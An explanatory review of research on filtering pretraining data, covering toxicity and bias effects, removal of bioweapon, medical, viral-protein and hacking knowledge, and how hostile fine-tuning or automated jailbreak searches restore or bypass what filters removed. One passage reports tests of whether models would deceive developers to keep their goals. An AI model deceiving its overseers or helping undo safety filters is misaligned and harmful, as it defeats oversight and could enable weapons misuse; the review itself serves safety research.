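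To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers might also be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two possible causes.

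As a remedy, the company gave the remaining images different weights in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving twice as many cats as dogs. Doubling the loss for every dog picture has the same effect as showing each one twice, which restores the balance.

Nobody had to decide in advance which subjects needed more weight. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a given image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, using equal samples of each. The weight of an image was then

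P(full | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, pictures like it are four times as common there as in the filtered one, so the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise only the broad kinds of image that the filter had made less common. A more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule.

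With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the new weights, its pictures also became much more like the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had also drawn mostly men as chief executives, so the method left the original bias in place.

The same calculation would work for text, since the training program can also multiply the loss on a document, but only if some examples survive the filter. If a filter removed half of the pages in a dialect, doubling the weight of the rest would restore the dialect's share of the training, but the model would learn the dialect from pages by fewer writers on fewer subjects.

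## Whether removing toxic text makes a model less toxic or biased

Researchers test whether a filter improves a model's behaviour by training one model with the filter and another without it. They have run such experiments for several years, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. They agree that a model trained on less abuse writes less of it. But some recent results suggest that deleting abuse is a poor way to get a model that behaves well after fine-tuning, and several early results show that a model can become more polite but less fair.

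### Counting toxic continuations

The usual test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half and had a model continue the first half 25 times. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The main result is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

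For the smallest GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, that share was 88% when the first half was toxic and 48% when it was harmless. A single answer is much less likely than this to be toxic. If all harmless prompts were equally risky, a model that wrote something toxic 2.6% of the time would reach 48% over 25 tries, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

Gehman and colleagues then tried a blocklist on the output, setting the probability of every word on Shutterstock's list to zero so the model could never write one. This reduced the shares only to 81% and 43%, because a model can easily be abusive without using any listed word. Even that small gain may be overstated, since toxicity classifiers react strongly to swearwords and tend to give the same contempt a lower score without them. Further training on low-toxicity web pages worked much better, reducing the shares to 59% and 23%.

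While that experiment cleaned up a finished model, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested filtering before training. The DeepMind team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then retrained it from scratch on three versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They also tried an output filter. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepted the first one it rated almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none qualified.

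| Model and treatment | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-2, listed words banned | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-2, further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| DeepMind's model, trained on all of C4 | 87% | 44% |
| Trained on the 85% of documents scoring up to 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
| Trained on the 57% scoring up to 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| Trained on the 22% scoring up to 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
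| All of C4, plus the output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest corpus filter, plus the output filter | 8% | 1% |

Each stricter corpus filter made the model less toxic, which is good evidence that the toxic text was causing some of the toxic output. But the output filter alone did better than the strictest corpus filter, which discarded 78% of the documents. It did so even though the comparison favoured the corpus filter, because Perspective was used both to choose that filter's training text and to score the results.

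The strictest corpus filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The filtered model's loss was roughly that of a model a third its size. Its accuracy on a test of guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones.

### Less toxic and more biased

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per continuation. The average human rating fell along with Perspective's, so the models really had become less toxic. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Real abuse had become rare, so the classifier's mistakes made up a larger share of what it flagged.

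Many of those mistakes involved the names of groups. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the remaining scores might mostly have taught the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

A rater can judge whether a single text is toxic, but bias usually appears only when someone compares how a model treats different groups. The DeepMind team made such a comparison using Wikipedia sentences about actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for women. It also raised losses across ethnic groups, most of all on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

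The pattern was similar for dialect. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. When the researchers used tweets in each dialect as prompts, Perspective classified 22% of the filtered model's outputs as toxic after African American English and 14% after White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects, before or after filtering. The apparent difference in toxicity may therefore come largely from the classifier, but the wider gap in prediction doesn't depend on Perspective's scores.

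Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from methods that leave the pretraining corpus alone. They started from GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, and tried four treatments:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes
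- GeDi, which mixes the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text
- an output filter that picks the least toxic of ten continuations

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. To test the effect of dialect, they paired tweets in African American English with equivalents in White-aligned English, so a difference in subject can't explain the result. Untreated GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American English versions. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, the ratio was almost 400. Few developers would use a setting that extreme, but the ratio rose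 steadily as GeDi's strength increased.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations by treated and untreated models for 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the treated models less toxic but worse at keeping to the subject, especially after prompts in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used in all four methods, because those comments have the bias that Sap and colleagues had found. A corpus filter that relied on such labels would have the same bias.

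A small change in loss can also conceal a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the average loss on a document of *n* tokens by more than

−(ln ε) / *n*.

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of a model's texts about actresses. The filtered model would hardly ever write about an actress, yet for a text of 100 tokens the bound is 4.6/100, or 0.046 per token, which is smaller than most of the differences between models in these experiments.

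These tests measure whether a model can still handle text by or about a group. They don't measure how often it gives stereotyped answers, such as choosing the Arab woman when asked who was a bad driver. If the model learned that association from polite text, a toxicity filter has no obvious way to change the answer.

### Producing abuse and recognising it

The training text of DeepMind's model had already been filtered with C4's word list before any of these filters were applied. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the list, so they could test the list's effect on a model. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections from C4 and the Pile. For the toxicity experiments, they filtered with Perspective at several thresholds, and in one case removed the *least*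 toxic documents instead.

They measured each model's toxic output using the RealToxicityPrompts sentences and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure how well each model recognized offensive text, they fine-tuned it to identify such text and tested it on collections of labelled examples. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
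|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Pages matching Shutterstock's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The blocklist did make the model less toxic. The share of toxic continuations to prompts about gender, race and religion fell from 3.9% to 2.3%. But the list removed 21.4% of the text, while the classifier achieved about the same result by removing 14.2%. On the Pile, removing 29.3% of the text with the list reduced toxic output by 28.0%, while removing 19.3% with the classifier reduced it by 26.7%. Some of the classifier's advantage may be artificial, because Perspective again both selected the text to remove and scored the output.

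Filtering does make models worse at recognising abuse, but mostly by a small amount. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The score on the last round of DynaHate, whose examples are written to be hard for classifiers, fell further, from 84.2 to 75.6. Every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples of abuse, and for easier cases these may have made up for what the filter removed.

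Filtering also lowered scores on question answering unrelated to abuse, by an average of 1.2% at the 0.7 threshold and 2.7% at 0.3. Longpre and colleagues note that having less training text might explain the drop.

Unlike toxicity filters, quality filters made the models more toxic, though they improved most question answering. Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, they scored high for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources, and removing them cut toxic output by 6.2%. If a developer applies both filters, their effects on toxicity may partly cancel out.

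### Why a model might need to know abuse

A model can refuse to write abuse only if it can distinguish abuse from other text. Fine-tuning can then teach it to refuse when it detects abuse. If the corpus contained little abuse, the model may distinguish it poorly, and fine-tuning may suppress harmless text as well or miss subtle insults. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out a subject such as medicine makes it easier for a model to refuse questions about it, and suggest that the model only has to detect unfamiliar terms. That doesn't help with abuse, which usually consists of familiar words.

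Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea by adding toxic text on purpose. They assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length one. At a value near 1, pushing the model away from one concept also pushes it strongly along another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as they added examples of it.

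They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25% of each model's training data. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations identified toxic text slightly more accurately when the corpus included 4chan. The researchers also tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

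| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was the more toxic of the two, consistent with the earlier experiments. After any of the treatments, it was the less toxic. Weak steering provides the strongest evidence, because the two models' losses on ordinary text were almost the same afterwards, at 2.63 and 2.65. Strong steering made the 4chan model's toxicity very low but also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

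Li and colleagues also used an automated method to search for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With so few requests, the 7.5-point difference could be due to chance.

Welbl and colleagues had earlier found the opposite of what Li and colleagues did. When they steered their models with PPLM, more filtering made the models less toxic. Among toxic prompts, 76% still led to at least one toxic continuation from the model trained on all of C4, compared with 37% for the most strictly filtered one. The two teams used different steering methods and different corpora. Welbl and colleagues removed text from an already fairly clean corpus, while Li and colleagues added extremely abusive text to it. Neither result justifies a general rule about how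 much abuse a corpus should contain.

A developer can also use a separate model to recognise abuse. DeepMind got its lowest toxicity without PPLM by combining the strictly filtered model with an output classifier trained on labelled comments. The model generating the text therefore didn't need to recognise everything it should avoid. This works less well when the task is to recognise abuse, for example when a user asks the model to moderate a forum or explain why a remark is insulting.

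### Rewriting and adding text

A developer can keep the information in a harmful page while changing how the page presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones as lessons, conversations and other explanatory text. They used the worst pages to produce dialogues where an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics of such requests.

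The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures, fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics. The last step matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They measured the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, including requests for help with hacking or fraud as well as for abusive language.

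| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of unsafe text in its training data, though selecting pages this way may also have changed the range of subjects covered. Before the further training on mathematics, all the fine-tuned models they compared complied with almost no harmful requests. The benefit of changing the pretraining text therefore appeared when later training weakened the models' refusals, and anyone can do such training on an open-weight model.

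The team lowered the rate further, to about 8%, by keeping a warning marker in harmful training text. While the model writes, a program discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at around 30%.

Rewriting can introduce errors. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about a picture of people "hanging from trees". The original doesn't mention trees, and the mob used a lamp post. The printed part of the conversation also leaves out the city and the year. Maini and colleagues produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, far too much for people to check for such mistakes.

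*Alignment Pretraining* compared deleting text with adding it, on a different subject, AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of higher-quality text. For one model, they removed the pages that their blocklist of AI-related terms flagged, about 9% of the web text, and repeated some of the remaining pages to keep the amount of training text the same. For two other models, they kept everything and added synthetic stories and articles, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

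The researchers then asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take in thousands of situations, such as whether to deceive its developers to avoid losing its goals. The unfiltered model picked the bad action 45% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so it had only a slight preference for good behaviour. Filtering reduced the rate to 31%, and adding the good examples reduced it to 9%. The good examples also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks that they had kept out of the synthetic text. Adding bad examples raised the rate on the main questions to 51% but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

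After the same safety fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result, and the researchers suggest a similar explanation, that fine-tuning can more easily target behaviour the model has clearly learned.

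Most of the benefit from good examples appeared even when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could try this without restarting pretraining. It may not work for prejudice, because the experiments tested choices about how an AI system behaves, and a model might learn to describe a well-behaved assistant while keeping its associations about women or Arabs. A comparable test for prejudice would add accurate, ordinary text about a maligned group and then question the model about that group.

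### What carries over to larger models

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) examined a more general version of the argument that models benefit from bad text, asking whether any of the usual filters would still help a developer with unlimited computing power. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, the smallest with 670 million tokens, and compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. They trained many of the models on the same text repeatedly.

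Most of the filters always helped the smallest model, but from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. Adding documents with shuffled words also improved a sufficiently large model, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep junk separate from useful text. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that unrelated tasks stop interfering with each other once there is enough capacity to represent them all.

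For all of Common Crawl, they estimate that a model trained on the unfiltered text would overtake one trained on a common filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest known training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly one two-thousandth as many, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Their estimates therefore imply that quality filters are still worthwhile for the models of 2026.

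The result also gives little evidence about toxicity, because the main measure was loss on three fairly clean collections, one of them C4. A model could become excellent at predicting such text and also better at writing abuse. They expect plausible falsehoods, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen", to do more damage than obvious junk. A stereotype stated in ordinary prose is much closer to that sentence than to a page of shuffled words, so a large model may not be able to ignore it.

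Beam has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest models in any of these experiments. The link between toxic training text and toxic output probably still holds at that size, since it appeared in every experiment that varied the amount of toxic text, and larger models are still trained to predict whatever their corpus contains. The damage to dialects comes from biased labels, so a larger model wouldn't prevent it. The damage might be milder, though, because a corpus of trillions of tokens would still contain many pages in a dialect after filtering removed the same share of them.

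The exact settings are unlikely to carry over. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount of toxic text by experiment, and their 10% came from models trained on about a thousandth as many tokens as Beam. It is also unclear how much of any difference made in pretraining would remain after the fine-tuning that large developers now do. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, fine-tuning hid the difference almost completely until they trained the models on something else.

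## Whether removing dangerous knowledge makes a model less able to do harm

A model can be abusive without any special information, but it can't explain how to make a particular toxin without the right facts. Filtering might therefore work better at preventing help with dangerous tasks than at preventing abuse, provided the model can't look the facts up or work them out. Researchers usually test this on harmless knowledge that resembles the dangerous kind, called proxy knowledge. They remove it from the training corpus, then measure how much of it the model still has and how easily someone could put it back.

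### A blocklist backed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* describes such an experiment by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted a model that knew little of the biology related to bioweapons. They used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and used those terms as a blocklist. A document passed if it contained fewer than two of the terms. About 91.6% of the web documents passed.

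A classifier can then correct some of the blocklist's mistakes by reviewing the documents it flags. The team trained one on 198,184 examples to tell the proxy material from general biology and from other text. Running it took about 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model. If the flagged documents were of average length, running the classifier on the whole corpus without the blocklist would have taken about twelve times as much, or a tenth of the training computation.

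Yet a plain blocklist did most of the filtering for the team's models. The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructive material. From the web text, they deleted every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. For one model, they filtered the last 50 billion tokens the same way. For another, they also ran the classifier on that last portion and kept the flagged documents it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%, so if the classifier was right, nearly half of the documents the blocklist flagged there were harmless.

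A similar rule did more damage in C4, where a single everyday word could get a page removed. Technical terms seldom have a second, everyday meaning, and a document had to contain two of them to fail this filter. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models had as much training as the unfiltered one.

### What the filtered models could and could not do

The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The team tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about subjects close to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test that never shows the model the options together, but measures the probability the model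 assigns to each answer separately.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and they also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The team found no net loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The next test was hostile fine-tuning, in which someone trains the finished model on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, covering 305 million tokens. They resisted it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. It soon stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The same fine-tuning did not restore any of the filtered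 models' missing knowledge, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

Filtering did nothing to stop a model from using facts in the prompt. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using supplied facts, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. However, a model might help a novice by explaining a paper they couldn't follow on their own.

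They also tried teaching the models falsehoods about the subject, expecting that these would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models pick the answer that looked right.

These results only measure how well the models answer questions, which is very different from carrying out laboratory work. The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and never turned any of them into chatbots.

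### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic ran its own test at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus and training a medium-sized model on what was left. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed

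(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

of the model's margin over a guesser. At the same threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

A third of the margin is much less than *Deep Ignorance* achieved, but the two tests aren't closely comparable. Anthropic's unfiltered model had learned little of the subject, so there was little to remove. Anthropic also filtered with a classifier aimed at harmful content, while the list in *Deep Ignorance* included terms as general as "pathogen". A filter that also removes related science may well leave the model with fewer clues to the answers.

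Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of finding the harmful documents. They scored most of them by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, reached 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.94, and only the small one was cheap enough to run on the whole corpus. They then had Sonnet recheck what the small model flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The F1 scores came from documents that language models wrote for the purpose, and real web pages may differ enough to make the scores misleading.

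Another variant added a blocklist. The researchers compiled names connected with such weapons and measured how densely each document used them. Removing documents flagged by either the classifier or the list gave no consistent improvement over the classifier alone, probably because the classifier had already caught most of the documents containing those names. This is compatible with the success of the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, because that list was a filter that took little compute and flagged far too many documents, whereas Anthropic used its list to find documents that a good classifier had missed.

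### Filtering words instead of documents

Part of the problem may be that whole documents are too large a unit to filter. Rathi and Radford, who filtered single tokens about medicine, express a filter's effect as a compute slowdown. A 30-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents slowed learning roughly 30-fold, while removing tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold.

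Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean the model knew 7,000 times less. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss 56% higher.

Token filtering directly interferes with text prediction, so Rathi and Radford checked the result in other ways. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams. Their scores held up in other sciences and the humanities but fell slightly in biology. When answering health questions in their own words, the models used medical terms but almost never correctly, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

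A model that confidently gives false health information could hurt someone, so a developer would want it to refuse health questions. The researchers trained their models to refuse these questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the tokens visible, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

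This control is limited because the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both fields couldn't easily train the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

### When the labels are wrong

Token filtering needs a label for every token, which is too many for people to label by hand. Rathi and Radford instead used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's internal activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label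 the whole corpus.

When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier because it removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But the strictest filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

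*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) regards bad labels as the main weakness of filtering. It reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, and blames this for the removal of over 8% of the corpus. However, the blocklist alone removed that 8%, so the precision and recall figures may describe the blocklist instead. The paper proposes knowledge localization as an alternative, which leaves the dangerous text in the corpus but confines what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can later delete.

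The developer first reserves a small share of the model's parameters. The training program adjusts only these parameters for documents labeled dangerous and switches them off for documents labeled safe, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents with no clear label can change any of the model's parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Localization helps with dangerous documents that nobody labelled. Shilov and colleagues found that such documents still mostly changed the reserved parameters, presumably because those parameters had already specialised in the subject. In one experiment, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. As they left more of the Spanish stories unlabelled, filtering quickly stopped working, while localization deteriorated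 more slowly. But localization left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

In a more realistic test, researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, localization left less biology knowledge in the model than filtering did. Training with localization took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

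The team then measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the model's knowledge of biology, as Rathi and Radford had done for medicine. Both teams compared their methods with RMU, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. In the table, a figure of 3 means that undoing the safeguard took three times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

| Safeguard | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) |
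|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Filtering documents, including related sciences | not tested | 7.1 |
| Masking the loss on tokens | 3 | not tested |
| Removing tokens | 13 | not tested |
| Localization | not tested | 7.1 |

Every method applied during pretraining outlasted RMU, but the advantage of filtering documents ranged from 1.5-fold to about sevenfold, so it evidently depends on the model, the subject and the corpus. Localization was no more durable than the stricter document filter, but it tolerates missing labels, which is useful to a developer who can't reliably recognise dangerous text. However, it was tested on children's stories and Wikipedia, and may not tolerate missing labels as well in text about weapons.

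### The price of putting the knowledge back

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the results of *Deep Ignorance* as good news because filtering was over ten times as effective as later safeguards at resisting hostile fine-tuning. In October 2026, researchers from the same institute and several partners published a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They studied models that learn from chains of amino acids instead of sentences. During training, a program hides some of the amino acids and the model predicts them. Biologists can then use the model to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein.

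Models trained on proteins could help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral data out of the training set. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their labels were much better than those available for filtering web pages, because a public database records which organism each protein comes from. For their strictest filter, they also removed close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms.

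The filter worked at first, and it worked better on larger models. The researchers measured how well each model ranked mutations by their effects, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. However, most of the damage to viral predictions was in a single family, the retroviruses. For the other families, the researchers couldn't be confident that filtering had made the predictions worse.

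Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, which used the largest model, took between $47 and $79 of processor time. Larger models cost more to restore, but at these prices the increase would hardly deter anyone. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, which would matter little to someone interested only in viruses. Bad labels are unlikely to explain the result, since the database made viral proteins easy to identify.

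Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the model's 550 billion training tokens. Removing the filter can therefore be inexpensive even if it is ten times as durable as competing methods.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and *Deep Ignorance* argues that getting this text is harder than the fine-tuning. The paper concedes that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. But WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Working instructions for a weapon might be much harder to assemble. This obstacle is largely absent for viral proteins, because their sequences are in public databases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity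 Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data are public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters an attacker but doesn't block one. It adds that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models, so lack of technical skill may become less of an obstacle too.

### A hacking score that stayed high

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of a far larger model, because anyone would be able to download the model. In Moonshot's own test, in which a model tries to exploit flaws in real software, a version that had kept the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%.

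The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still good at hacking. It solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3, so it kept five sixths of the improvement. The cuts did bring it below an open rival from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test. That helped meet Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do.

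This did not test filtering a pretraining corpus. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, above all in much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The new model therefore probably retained whatever K3 had learned about software flaws in pretraining. Removing that material from the original corpus might have had a larger effect, but it would have required retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters from scratch. The weights are now public (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so others can try to train the missing skill back in.

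### Facts, manners and skills

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on abusive text, in which models sometimes behaved better after fine-tuning if their corpus had included bad examples. *Deep Ignorance* suggests reconciling them by separating knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests.

A precise fact, such as the temperature at which a certain enzyme stops working, may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never processed them has no good way to guess it. Removing the worst pages does less to prevent insults, because the model can still assemble them from common words and the many ways people express contempt. A model that has learned to recognise contempt may also be easier to train not to express it, whereas a model doesn't need to know the steps for making a weapon to refuse to give them.

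The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. As a partial check, they tested the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered web pages, and found that filtering did not consistently make the models' good behaviour more resistant to hostile fine-tuning. The result is consistent with the hypothesis, but those models were smaller and trained on a different corpus, so the comparison is imperfect.

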